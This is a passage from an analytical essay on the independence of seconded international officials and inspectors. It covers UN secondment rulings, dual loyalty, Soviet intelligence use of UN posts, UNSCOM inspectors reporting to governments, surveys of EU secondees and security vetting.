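Before the Qiu ruling, the UN created secondments by exchanging letters with the government and adding a note to the official's letter of appointment. The United Nations' *Secondment from government service* (1991) reports that after the ruling it needed complex written agreements among the UN, the government and the official. The Secretary-General found these cumbersome, partly because national laws differ, and proposed that a letter of appointment signed by both sides should be conclusive proof of a secondment. This would have undone much of the ruling, since Qiu and his colleagues had accepted such letters. The current Staff Regulations are a compromise under which the letter is evidence of a secondment, together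 with documents showing the terms that the state and the official agreed to.

A 1980 ruling set an earlier precedent for nuclear inspectors. The tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which also hears complaints from IAEA staff, sided with Rosescu, a Romanian official whose contract the agency had declined to extend after his government objected. The tribunal held that the head of an organization must put the organization's interests before those of others. Schwebel thought the UN should have followed the same principle in Yakimetz's case.

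### What the official stands to lose

These rulings protect officials who are prepared to sue. Most have good reasons not to quarrel with their government at all.

The right to return is the most visible tie, and US law sets out its terms. A federal agency can "detail" an employee to an international organization for up to five years, with a possible extension of three. He remains the agency's employee and keeps his seniority and benefits. An employee can also "transfer", which means joining the organization's own staff. If he leaves it within the permitted period and applies within 90 days, the agency must take him back in his old job or one of similar seniority, status and pay. Such a guarantee can make an official more independent than one whose return depends on his minister's goodwill, because he doesn't need to please anyone to get his job back.

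Even a good guarantee of return covers only the job the seconded official left. His superiors at home decide on his next promotion, and they have seen little of his work for several years. They will hear, however, if he signs a report that embarrasses his country, and they can promote somebody else without having to punish him.

Governments can also top up an official's international salary or take part of it back. The three Chinese reporters alleged that their mission had demanded money from their salaries and singled them out for removal because they refused. The Tribunal did not rule on this claim because they had submitted it too late. The UN told them that it was examining both deductions from and supplements to staff pay. Either practice gives the home state some control over an official's pay, though an official is less likely to complain about a supplement.

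Family ties are harder to break. Qiu told the UN that he feared for his family as well as himself if he had to return to China. The host state's immigration rules add to the pressure. When the three men left the UN, it reminded them that their permission to stay in the United States ended automatically with their jobs. So an official who loses his post after defying his government may have to return home. Yakimetz avoided this by asking for asylum, but few officials will go that far over a disputed finding.

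### The limits on gratis personnel

Experts whom a government pays directly have all these ties and no UN salary to offset them. The UN took on many such experts in the 1990s, when peacekeeping grew faster than the budget for running it and wealthier states lent military officers to UN headquarters. Poorer states, which could not afford to do the same, objected that rich countries were in effect buying posts and upsetting the geographical balance of the staff.

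A 1997 General Assembly resolution barred the UN from using gratis personnel to save money or replace staff, with two exceptions. The Secretary-General may accept them for a limited and specified time to do very specialized work that UN staff cannot do. He may also accept them as urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task until the Assembly has decided how to fund it. After the resolution, the UN phased out the lent officers in its peacekeeping department.

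The Assembly acted mainly out of concern for fairness among states, and less out of concern about divided loyalty. This may explain why the first exception is so convenient for an inspectorate, whose seconded experts nearly always do very specialized work.

### Career staff or staff on loan

In 1945 the commission that prepared the UN Secretariat warned that officials on temporary loan, who relied on their governments for their later careers, would not put the UN's interest entirely ahead of their own country's. Hammarskjöld quoted this warning in his Oxford lecture when he argued for keeping short-term officials to about a third of the Secretariat. He was answering governments that wanted most posts to go to officials on loan. He thought this would turn an international secretariat into an intergovernmental one.

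Some states had already arranged this for their own nationals. Schwebel cited 1986 figures on the share of each country's UN staff on fixed-term contracts.

| Nationality | Staff on fixed-term contracts, 1986 |
|---|---|
| Soviet | 100% |
| Chinese | 32% |
| French | 18.5% |
| American | 16.4% |
| British | 14% |

Fixed-term staff are not necessarily on loan, so the figures overstate secondment for some countries. Schwebel doubted that a state that requires all its nationals to be on loan is keeping its promise not to influence them. The expert group that reviewed the UN in 1986 proposed that no more than half of any country's nationals should have fixed-term contracts, and Schwebel welcomed the proposal. The General Assembly endorsed the group's recommendations, according to the United Nations.

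A limit for each country can prevent a concentration of seconded staff that Hammarskjöld's overall limit allows. In a hypothetical inspectorate of 300 staff, 30 might come from one powerful state, all on loan, while everyone else has a career contract. Only a tenth of the staff would be on loan, well within Hammarskjöld's limit of a third, yet one government would control the future of all its nationals there. Neither limit is based on measurements of how officials behaved, and Hammarskjöld offered his third as a rough judgement from experience.

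Secondment also has defenders. In December 1990, seven months after the Qiu judgement, the General Assembly affirmed that secondment does not conflict with the Charter and can benefit both the UN and its members. Ruedas had pointed out that eminent UN officials had come on loan and that the United States had its own legislation for lending people. Even in Qiu, the United Nations Administrative Tribunal thought that a properly run rotation could provide the UN with trained linguists and, when they went home, provide China with experts who had better language skills. Hammarskjöld also said that officials on loan did valuable work.

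Inspectorates have a stronger case for borrowing staff than a translation service does, because some of the expertise they need quickly becomes outdated. A career inspector who left an enrichment plant fifteen years ago still knows how a centrifuge works, but one who had been away from a frontier AI laboratory for even two years would probably have missed a great deal.

The claim that secondment makes states trust an organization is harder to assess. A government may find an inspectorate's conclusions easier to accept if its own people helped to reach them. But if it trusts those people because it controls their careers, other governments have the same reason to distrust them. Seconding inspectors from several rival states may ease this problem, but it does not make any of them more independent.

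The Qiu judgement suggests a way to use seconded experts while weakening their tie to the home government. They depend less on that government if they know that the organization can keep them without its consent. The 1982 resolution gave UN staff that prospect after five years, and by 1991 career appointments had increased substantially among nationals of countries that used to send almost everyone on fixed-term contracts. An inspectorate that relies on fixed-term contracts, as the IAEA does, has much less to offer an expert who wants to stay.

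## Dual loyalty: its forms and the evidence for each

An official has dual loyalty when he owes a duty to an international organization and keeps ties of career, pay, law or allegiance to his home state. Nearly every seconded official is in this position, and many probably never do anything wrong because of it. These ties can affect an official's conduct in four ways, and each needs a different kind of proof.

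| Form | What the official does | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Works for an intelligence service and uses the international job as a disguise | A conviction, the service's own files, or a defector who knew the officer |
| Informal reporting | Does the job but tells his government what he sees | Messages, notes of debriefings, admissions, or a government's knowledge of something only inspectors knew |
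| Leaning judgement | Takes no instructions and reports to nobody, but gives his own country the benefit of the doubt | A pattern over many decisions in which people of different nationalities judge similar facts differently |
| Use after return | Serves faithfully, then uses what he learned in his next job at home | A protected method that appears in the home state's work soon afterwards and could not easily have come from elsewhere |

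### Intelligence officers under cover

The most detailed account of intelligence officers using UN jobs as cover concerns Soviet citizens. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) counted 773 of them across the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself and 69 at the IAEA. According to the report, about a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. Many others helped the KGB or the GRU, the civilian and military intelligence services, and all of them had to respond to KGB requests.

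If "Secretariat" means the UN itself, a quarter is about 117 people. But the committee used the word loosely and gave no separate share for the IAEA, so nobody can work out from its study how many of the 69 in Vienna were spies.

The study describes close supervision of all Soviet staff, whether or not they were spies. The Soviet mission in each city instructed them, evaluated their work and monitored their loyalty. They had to report every contact with a foreigner, including meetings at work, and they avoided the UN's coffee shops because running into a Western friend there would mean writing a report. Once a year they reported on how useful their UN post was to the Soviet operation.

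They also handed their entire UN salaries to a finance clerk at the mission, who paid them what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The committee estimated that these kickbacks brought in $20 million a year. It traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates in international organizations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars.

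A UN job was very useful to an intelligence officer. UN staff were not subject to the travel restrictions on Soviet diplomats, and their UN identification did not show their nationality.

According to a footnote, US intelligence agencies prepared the study for the committee. They were describing their main opponent and arguing for a stronger Western response, so their claims need support from elsewhere. The headcount has that support, because the CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984) used staff lists published by the organizations themselves to list 67 Soviets at the IAEA. The CIA also wrote that most Soviet staff were on loan and took orders from Moscow, but it was hardly an independent source for that claim. Neither document explains the basis for the figure of a quarter.

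The committee named a few individuals. Anatoliy Andreyev, a UN librarian, met a civilian employee of the American armed forces at a professional conference near New York in 1973. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year, and then Andreyev offered money for classified ones. He left the country after the United States quietly protested. Kirill Chekotillo, a GRU officer in the UN's political department, visited American research institutes posing as a German who worked on the law of the sea, and learned about US oceanographic research. He resigned when the United States complained to the Secretary-General.

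Neither man faced a trial that would have tested the accusations. The only prosecution in the study is that of Arne Treholt, a Norwegian diplomat who met his KGB officer in the UN library. A Norwegian court convicted him of espionage later in 1985. His case shows that the KGB used UN buildings, but it provides little evidence about UN staff because he worked for Norway's delegation, not the UN. The committee also cited an unnamed defector on the personal information the legal department held about UN employees.

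This evidence establishes that the Soviet Union placed intelligence officers in the UN and controlled its other nationals there, but not what share of its nationals were intelligence officers. The study's account of the IAEA concerns jobs in libraries and research offices, which from the late 1950s gave Soviet staff legitimate access to Western equipment, publications and software. The study does not describe a Soviet inspector who stole secrets from a plant.

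Widespread suspicion also changed how the UN worked. The CIA cited academic studies which found that other member states had largely neutralized Soviet influence in the department serving the Security Council by creating other groups of staff to bypass the department. An inspectorate could protect itself by bypassing a suspect inspector in the same way, but that inspector would then do no useful work.

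Western governments have faced similar accusations. *MI6 officers worked in Iraq as UN inspectors* (Lashmar and Usborne, 1999) reported in January 1999 that officers of Britain's foreign intelligence service had served under cover with UNSCOM, the commission that disarmed Iraq, from soon after its creation in 1991. The report relied on unnamed sources in the British government and at the UN. One source said that an officer had "joined for a period", and others may have followed in rotation. The Foreign Office declined to comment on intelligence matters. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Soviet cases, which includes names and dates.

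### Experts who report home

UNSCOM could not easily have known whether a weapons expert sent by Britain was a spy. It had a very small permanent staff and borrowed the rest from more than 40 countries. According to Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, it had no means of checking the people it borrowed and saw no particular reason to try. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy head, told her that the Red Cross "doesn't have chemical weapons experts" and that UNSCOM would ask a country for three linguists without specifying where they should come from.

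UNSCOM relied instead on a special service agreement that each expert signed. Under the agreement, information from the inspections belonged to UNSCOM, and the expert could not pass it to his government without the Executive Chairman's permission. When a peer asked in the House of Lords whether inspectors reported to anyone besides the UN, a British minister described the same undertaking but did not say whether inspectors kept to it (Hansard, 1997).

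Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, worked for UNSCOM for most of the period from 1991 until he resigned in August 1998. Two months later he gave a long interview, the Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998). His contracts show how blurred the position of seconded experts could be. He was on the UN payroll until February 1994, then went back to the Marines, who lent him to UNSCOM for a few months that autumn. From July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid him to work there, because new UN staffing rules prevented the UN from rehiring him. Every six months UNSCOM had to ask the US government to extend the arrangement.

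Ritter recalled that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, expected that a missile expert from a government laboratory would share some information with his employer. Ekeus asked governments to be open about what they wanted to know. If Ekeus approved, the expert could report home without breaking his agreement. Britain and the United States worked with Ekeus in this way, as Russia and France did at first.

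Ritter thought this was naive. He said that every inspector provided by a government reported privately to it, and that many academics and industry experts did the same with their own governments. Some debriefing was quite open. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where they briefed teams on the way into Iraq and debriefed them on the way out. The findings went to the governments, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM.

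His accusations against Russia were more serious. He said that it sent some inspectors purely to collect information, that they reported to Russian intelligence throughout training and the mission, and that Russian embassy officials in Baghdad passed what they heard to Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. Other commission officials told Crossette that Iraq had received advance warnings of early inspections, apparently from Russians, until UNSCOM found the leaks and changed its procedures. If so, the leaks could have ruined inspections.

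Ritter is a good witness to only some of this. He used Gateway himself and had little reason to invent debriefings by his own side. But he could not have known what hundreds of inspectors told their governments, so his "every" is best read as meaning that the practice was normal. His knowledge of Russian and French conduct came partly from American and British security reports. He was also describing colleagues he distrusted, though he praised two Russians, Nikita Smidovich and Igor Mitrokhin, as thoroughly professional. He had gone with Smidovich on one of UNSCOM's most sensitive missions.

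He also admitted his own double standard, saying that nobody minded the debriefings "when the government's on your side". But a member state on the other side could hardly be expected to accept that rule.

Distrust made UNSCOM secretive with its own people. Ritter refused to file some of his inspection reports in New York, partly because he thought French colleagues would tell Paris what was in them. On surprise inspections, most of his team learned their destination from sealed envelopes opened on the road. These precautions probably prevented leaks, but they caused political problems. When Iraq blocked an inspection and the Security Council asked what the inspectors had been looking for, UNSCOM often could not answer, because Ritter and others believed that Russia, France and China would tell Iraq.

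### David Kay's telephone calls

The best-documented case of inspectors reporting home took place in view of the Iraqis in September 1991, when Iraqi forces held a team led by David Kay, an American nuclear expert, for four days in a parking lot at Iraq's atomic energy commission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors’ Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, members of the team used a satellite telephone to report their findings to the US State Department. Tariq Aziz called Kay a CIA agent. The UN later apologized because the inspectors had given the information directly to the Americans.

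The team had an obvious reason to get its findings out quickly, since the Iraqis might have seized whatever it was holding. But that does not explain why the call went to Washington before the inspectors' own organization had decided what to share. The apology was about who received the findings, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the findings were false.

In 1992 Kay defended the people on his teams, arguing that only someone who had worked in a weapons facility, or knew how to build one, could take one apart, and that a person who was good at photographing documents had probably learned it somewhere. He conceded that the teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies but insisted that they were not spying on Iraq. He and others described the relationship with the agencies as otherwise one-way, with information flowing to the inspectors, but the telephone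 calls had carried information from the inspectors to the agencies.

Kay left the UN partly because the accusation meant he could not return to Baghdad. He thought the UN had made matters worse by refusing to disclose anything about its inspectors' backgrounds, because its silence confirmed what people already believed. Ritter acted on the same view by telling Iraqi officials at the outset that he had been an intelligence officer and had fought against them. Iraq still accused him of spying, but it had less to expose.

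### Why inspectors talked to governments

The inspectors needed intelligence from governments because Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. In June 1991 Iraq kept Kay's team out of a military site for three days while an American satellite filmed trucks carrying huge discs to another camp. Washington alerted the team through Bahrain, and the team went to the second camp and photographed the discs. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium and were the first solid proof of Iraq's bomb programme.

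Governments that give inspectors tips expect to hear what came of them. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that this feedback also helps the inspectors, because a government that learns an informant was wrong will discount what he says next, and one that sees its information used well will supply more. Feedback about equipment found in Iraq can also help the country it came from prosecute the exporter. The institute wanted this exchange to follow a controlled procedure and distinguished it from spying, in which a government uses inspectors for missions outside their mandate.

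This is a convincing case for letting the organization answer governments, but not for private debriefings, because the organization then cannot know what its inspectors passed on or whether that information was related to the tip. Ekeus tried to control the process by approving certain channels, though this depended heavily on his own judgement of whom to trust.

An inspector who follows every rule can still give a foreign government military information about the country he inspects. Iraq used the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam Hussein, to move forbidden material, so Ritter had to study how the unit worked. He discussed it with Israeli, American and British experts whom the Executive Chairman had authorized him to consult, and he accepted that what he learned was useful to their governments for purposes outside the inspectors' mandate. In January 1999 American newspapers,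 citing unnamed officials, reported that information from inspectors had helped to select targets for the previous month's air strikes.

Ritter's interview offers some evidence that home ties can make an official more independent by guaranteeing him a job to return to. Ritter thought that Ekeus could resist the Secretary-General partly because he was a senior Swedish ambassador and could leave UNSCOM whenever he liked. Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, hoped for a permanent UN job and, in Ritter's opinion, gave way to everyone. Ritter had come to object to how Butler ran UNSCOM, however, and may have been unfair to him.

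### Judgement that leans toward home

An inspector may refuse every request from his embassy and still see things as his country sees them. Tucker, the former inspector in Iraq, wrote that national interests influenced the thinking of many of his colleagues, "if only unconsciously". He also found that people from different countries usually formed a team quickly and came to identify strongly with the UN's mission. Both can be true, because an inspector devoted to the mission can still find an explanation for a missing drum of chemicals more plausible when it comes from his country's ally than from its rival.

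A single decision cannot reveal this kind of bias because an honest inspector might have made the same one, so a researcher would need to compare many decisions fairly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors from states friendly to the inspected state raise 4 queries per 100 visits, while other inspectors raise 8. The gap would suggest bias if managers had assigned inspectors to sites at random, but it would be weak evidence if they had sent those from friendly states to the simplest sites. No such study of inspectors seems to exist, and an outsider could not easily carry one out because inspection reports usually give the view of a whole team.

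The closest substitute is research on national officials on loan to the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. These officials must act only in the Commission's interest, while their home employers continue to pay their salaries. *National officials working for the commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes a survey sent to all 1,098 of them in early 2011, which about 400 answered. It asked how far they felt they represented the Commission in their daily work, and how far their own government. A similar pair of questions asked whose interests they emphasized when they put forward a proposal. The researchers subtracted one score from the other and found that respondents were generally more attached to the Commission than to their country.

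Researchers had expected seconded officials who planned to return to their old employer to be less independent, but found only weak support for this. How the Commission treated the officials mattered more. Those who felt treated like permanent staff behaved more like them. If this holds for inspectorates, excluding seconded experts from meetings over doubts about their loyalty may make them less loyal.

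*The Compound Machinery of Government*, an earlier study by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, combined three smaller surveys with 50 interviews. They questioned Nordic and Dutch officials serving at the Commission and Dutch officials who had left it. They reported 169 respondents, which seems to include seven former officials who never replied. The table shows the share of respondents who felt very or fairly strong loyalty to each body in their current job.

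| Loyalty to | Nordic, serving | Dutch, serving | Dutch, after secondment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or administration at home | 9% | 33% | 72% |
| National government at home | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| The Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
| The unit they work in | 84% | 98% | 90% |

The two Dutch columns suggest that loyalty depends on where people currently work, although the columns describe different people and so don't show any individual's loyalty changing. Nearly everyone was loyal to the unit where he worked at the time, and far more people felt loyal to the home administration after the secondment than during it. This is reassuring for an organization while its experts are serving, but less so about what they will do with its secrets afterwards.

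What people say about their own independence also needs to be checked against what they do. In the same surveys, 94% of the serving Dutch officials said that secondees act as independent experts, and only 2% said that they act as representatives of their states. Yet *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, Suvarierol and van den Berg's analysis of the Dutch answers, found that 53.3% of the serving officials sent written information to their home organization every month.

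Much of this was probably harmless, and some of it was welcome to the Commission, which likes to know early whether a proposal will offend a member state. One former official said that his head of unit had used him to leak information to the Dutch. But another said that early notice from Brussels allowed colleagues at home to prepare "sabotage strategies". An arms inspectorate could not tolerate such leaks, yet the official who described them may well have considered himself an independent expert.

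The interviews also give some idea of how officials' judgement can favour their home country without instructions. Dutch officials said that their ministry did not need to tell them what to write because they were already "thinking as a Dutchman". When they faced a new problem, they fell back on the solutions they knew from The Hague. One was careful about criticizing the Netherlands because he would be going back. He added that he would lose authority in the Commission if he sounded like a Dutch representative, so he also had a selfish reason to be objective.

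Seconded officials from some states may favour their home governments more than those from others. Several Dutch and Scandinavian officials claimed that France made much more use of its seconded officials than their own governments did, though rivals could be expected to say this. Stronger evidence comes from *Representative bureaucracy*, in which Murdoch, Trondal and Geys found that secondees from countries that preferred to keep regulatory powers at the national level were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their governments. By analogy, the states that least support an arms agreement might second the most partisan inspectors, but nobody has tested this.

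All these surveys rely on self-reports. Trondal and his co-authors warned that officials may have presented themselves in a good light, and that people who already liked the EU may have been more likely to apply. Connolly and Kassim (2016), in *Supranationalism in question*, criticized research on Commission staff more generally for relying on small samples or particular subgroups. The stakes are also lower at the Commission. The EU's member states are allies, and a Dutch official who annoys his government risks a dull posting when he returns, whereas a nuclear inspector from an authoritarian state may risk much more.

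Research on judges avoids one of these problems because it uses votes rather than stated attitudes. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, statistically analysed the judges' votes in disputes between states since 1946. They found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and also found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states.

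In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often voted together close to each other. He then compared their positions with those of their home states on a similar scale based on votes in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along much the same lines as their governments.

These judges have promised to be impartial and are trained to weigh arguments, so the results weaken Hammarskjöld's comparison between international officials and judges. The results do not show that any government gave an order, because the votes would look the same if a state had nominated a lawyer who already agreed with it.

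Inspectors have less room for bias than judges when they take routine measurements, which a colleague can check. But inspectors also decide which room to enter, which discrepancy to pursue and how to word a finding about a factory that could make either pesticide or nerve gas. The judges' record is a reason to watch for bias in these decisions. It also suggests that keeping inspectors away from their own country would not be enough, since the judges also seem to favor states that resemble their own or side with it.

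Bias that a government encourages may be easier to resist because colleagues are watching for it. Crossette reported that countries friendly to Iraq had expected their experts to influence UNSCOM's work, but that the experts usually had little success.

### What officials take home

Governments lend officials partly so that they come back knowing more. The Netherlands spent about 3 million euros a year on the salaries of its officials at the Commission, and expected them to return with inside knowledge and useful contacts. It got less than it hoped for. Suvarierol and van den Berg found that only 27 of 43 former secondees were working for the organization that had lent them. In their new jobs, 27.5% used their Commission contacts about once a month, 25% about once a year, and 17.5% never. Many had moved to jobs unrelated to their work in Brussels. The contacts remained valuable when the new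 job matched the old one, and one official boasted of getting information nobody else in his organization could get.

The figures suggest that the next job largely determines how much of their experience returning officials can exploit. But the figures measure only contacts, which fade as people move on. Technical knowledge may last longer. The figures also come from a system that encourages officials to take their experience home. Nobody has comparable figures for inspectors who left with secrets they had promised to keep.

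Such figures would be very hard to collect. The former inspector uses his knowledge in a ministry or laboratory that the inspectorate has no right to enter. He may simply steer colleagues away from a method he knows will fail, which leaves no record because they never run the experiment. If the home state's programme improves, published research, its own engineers' work or ordinary espionage could equally explain it. The people who know what happened also have reasons to keep quiet. The former inspector would be admitting a breach of secrecy, his employer would lose an advantage, and the inspected state might have to reveal the secret to complain that someone had taken it. The lack of proven cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often this happens.

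It is clearer that people can remember a lot of what they read. Ritter described reading revealing documents in Iraqi files and tossing them aside so that his escorts would not notice his interest. Later, at another site, he used what he remembered to catch officials in a lie. He also said that Wafiq al-Samarai, a former deputy head of Iraqi military intelligence who defected, reconstructed a five-page document from memory. UNSCOM eventually obtained what seemed to be the third page, and it matched his description exactly. Both stories come from Ritter and concern trained intelligence officers, but a specialist reading about his own subject has a similar advantage, because he knows which details matter.

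A promise of secrecy can stop an honest official from repeating what she learned, but she will still know it when she goes home. For example, an engineer inspecting a foreign enrichment plant might notice that the operators have given up on a certain type of bearing after years of trials. Her own team might then propose to use that bearing. If she objects, she uses the other state's secret. If she says nothing, she lets her employer waste years on a mistake she could have prevented. If she asks to leave the project, her colleagues may guess why.

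This engineer at least knows she has a problem. More often, what an engineer learned on inspections will affect which ideas seem promising to her, and after a year or two she may not remember where a hunch came from. She could then swear in good faith that she had never used anything she saw on an inspection, and neither she nor anyone else could tell whether that was true.

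## Security screening and why international organizations do it poorly

An organization that cannot tell afterwards whether an inspector used a secret has good reason to be careful about who gets access to it. Governments screen, or vet, people by checking their background, contacts and conduct before and during their access to secrets. International organizations check much less. They lack the means, and to screen a seconded inspector properly they would usually need help from the inspector's own government, which is the one they are worried about.

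### What a national clearance involves

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see secrets of a given level. In the United States, an applicant for a top-secret clearance fills in a long form about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records and with the files of the intelligence agencies. They also interview the applicant, neighbours and former colleagues. An official then weighs the results against published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money troubles. Britain's Developed Vetting works in much the same way and includes a long interview about the applicant's private life.

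Checks continue after hiring because people change. The United States used to reinvestigate holders of top-secret clearances about every five years and now relies increasingly on automated checks that detect an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. These checks can still fail. Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 before his arrest in 1994.

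A security clearance measures loyalty to the state that issues it. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required every US federal employee to be of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". An inspectorate instead needs to know whether an American on loan would break its rules if her own government asked her to. Someone who would gladly do so might easily get a clearance.

### What international organizations check

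The UN mostly checks qualifications and past misconduct. Its recruiters verify degrees and previous jobs and check references. Since 2018, UN bodies have shared a database, ClearCheck, to help them avoid rehiring people dismissed for sexual misconduct. Under a 2012 policy on human rights screening, candidates declare whether they have committed crimes or human rights violations, and a government that nominates someone must also vouch for that person's record. The staff rules also allow the Secretary-General to ask staff about their past or their conduct at any time, but the UN may not be able to verify the answers.

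IAEA vacancy notices for inspectors typically ask for a degree in science or engineering, experience in the nuclear field and medical fitness for work in radiation areas. The OPCW emphasizes training. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that eleven new inspectors had completed their mandatory training and certification in the past year, and that others had practised with live chemical agents or taken a course in investigative interviewing. It does not mention security screening, though a readiness report could easily omit that.

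The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "clearance" to mean the OPCW's own permission to see confidential information. The OPCW must notify a member state at least 30 days before it gives an employee access to confidential information about activities there. For inspectors, the notice proposing them for work in that state serves as this notification. The state can use the time to make its own inquiries, so the procedure leaves much of the investigation to governments.

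Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, requires different checks from recruitment. A recruiter confirms that a candidate really has a doctorate in chemistry, but a well-prepared spy is likely to pass such checks because he has a genuine degree, no criminal record and friendly referees. A counterintelligence officer investigates who paid for the doctorate, why a two-year gap followed it, and whom the candidate meets regularly.

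These organizations may do more screening than they disclose, since a procedure is less effective once spies know how it works. But there are several reasons to doubt that they do much.

### Why the gap is hard to close

An international organization has no police force or intelligence service. It can call a candidate's references, but it cannot obtain his bank records without consent, search intelligence files or follow him after work. It can ask for a police certificate, which the candidate gets from his own government. If another government has damaging information about him, it may withhold it to protect its source.

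Some states are much more likely than others to send intelligence officers, and a national security service would concentrate on their citizens. The UN, however, is supposed to treat its staff alike whatever their nationality. Investigating everybody thoroughly would be very expensive, but if an organization investigated only certain nationalities, their governments would object and could take the matter to the bodies that approve its budget.

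Staff also have stronger rights against an international employer than many government employees have when they lose a clearance. In the leading American case, recounted in the Federal Circuit's *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a labourer at a naval facility lost his job because the government denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the appeals board for federal employees could not review the substance of the denial. UN judges, by contrast, examine the reasons for ending or refusing an appointment, and in the Qiu case they refused to let the UN assess staff by their supposed intentions. Security screening is largely an attempt to judge intentions before people act on them. An organization that relied on a secret tip would have trouble defending its decision before such judges.

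Privacy is a security concern as well as a right. To screen staff properly, an organization would have to collect information about their debts, affairs and relatives abroad, the same information a foreign service would use to recruit them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1985 that Soviet officials in the UN personnel system were already using staff records to pick out possible recruits. A screening office with staff of many nationalities would hold much more sensitive files than ordinary staff records.

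### When the home state does the vetting

An organization could instead ask the home state to vouch for its nationals. The home state has their police and tax records and can interview their former neighbours, and often no one else can do a proper background check. But the home state will also vouch for any spy it has sent.

Soviet nominees to the UN were probably among the most carefully vetted people there. According to a study by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Soviet ministries nominated every candidate, the KGB investigated their backgrounds, and the Communist Party's Central Committee screened and approved each one. The UN information office in Moscow, formally part of the UN Secretariat, then completed the application papers. According to the study, the KGB staffed and controlled that office.

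The KGB supplied fictitious biographies for its officers. If Moscow particularly wanted a post and had no qualified candidate, someone falsified a résumé. A UN recruiter in New York who doubted a candidate's career history could have checked it only with the institutions that had invented it, and possibly through a UN office that the KGB ran.

The study gives no source for most of these details, but the problem exists whether or not they are right. The more control a state has over its records and institutions, the more convincing a false biography it can supply, and the harder it is for an outsider to check.

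Other governments can sometimes use their own intelligence to fill gaps in an organization's screening. The host state is the best source of this help, because it decides who may enter the country and has good reason to watch for foreign spies in its capital.

### The intern in The Hague

In April 2022 a man with Brazilian papers in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. The Dutch refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil. Two months later the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), announced that he was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence.

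The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. As an intern, Cherkasov would have had access to its building and computer systems. The AIVD thought he could also have recruited sources there and might have influenced criminal proceedings.

He was an "illegal", the intelligence services' term for an officer who lives abroad under a false identity with no visible link to his own country. Such an identity generally takes years to build. The AIVD released a life story he had written, which infonews.ca dated to around 2010. JusticeInfo's *Russian spy tried to penetrate war crimes court, say Dutch* reported that it included details of a trance music club and of a restaurant in Brasilia that served the "best brown stew in town".

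Cherkasov would have passed ordinary checks on his qualifications. He had earned a real master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington, and one of his professors there had written him a recommendation for the court. Extra scrutiny of Russians would not have caught him, because he applied as a Brazilian. The AIVD pointed out that illegals get access to information that would be closed to a Russian national.

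The AIVD has not explained how it identified him, and nothing in its announcement suggests that the court had suspected anything. The service informed the court and reported him to the immigration authorities, who could simply turn him away. If he had already been on the court's staff, removing him would have been slower and more public.

This was a clear success, but an inspectorate cannot plan on such luck. The AIVD said that illegals are hard to discover and often remain undetected, so one interception does not show how many got through. Relying on the host state also gives its intelligence service influence over who works for the organization. Many states would accept that from the Netherlands when the intruder is a proven impostor, but they would probably be less willing to accept it if the host state kept turning away genuine nationals of its rivals on evidence it would not show anyone.

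### The American loyalty programme

For more than thirty years the United States screened its own citizens who worked or wanted to work at the UN. The American government had pressed for the UN to be free to choose its staff, and at first it neither recommended nor cleared its nationals. In the autumn of 1949 it became worried about Communists in the Secretariat and made a secret, informal arrangement with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to comment on some employees and candidates.

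In *Circular airgram*, a message to 62 American posts abroad, acting US secretary of state Matthews (1953) admitted that these comments could be made "only in the most summary terms" because the information behind them was classified. Lie did not think he had the authority to dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so when he ended a Communist's employment, he had to rely on another power in the staff regulations.

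In the summer of 1952, a federal grand jury in New York began to investigate American staff at the UN, and two congressional subcommittees held hearings. Some UN employees refused to answer questions about Communist Party membership or espionage, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Lie suspended them or put them on leave, and then dismissed them. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Personnel Policy* (1953) quotes him as saying he had terminated the permanent staff among them for refusing to answer. According to Matthews, the grand jury had not indicted anyone by then.

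Lie had asked three lawyers, an American, a Belgian and a Briton, for advice. They told him to keep out or dismiss any American whom he had reasonable grounds to suspect of past, present or likely future espionage or subversion against the United States. They added that the United States should give him the information he needed to decide. President Truman formally provided for this in *Executive Order 10422*, issued on 9 January 1953, shortly before he left office.

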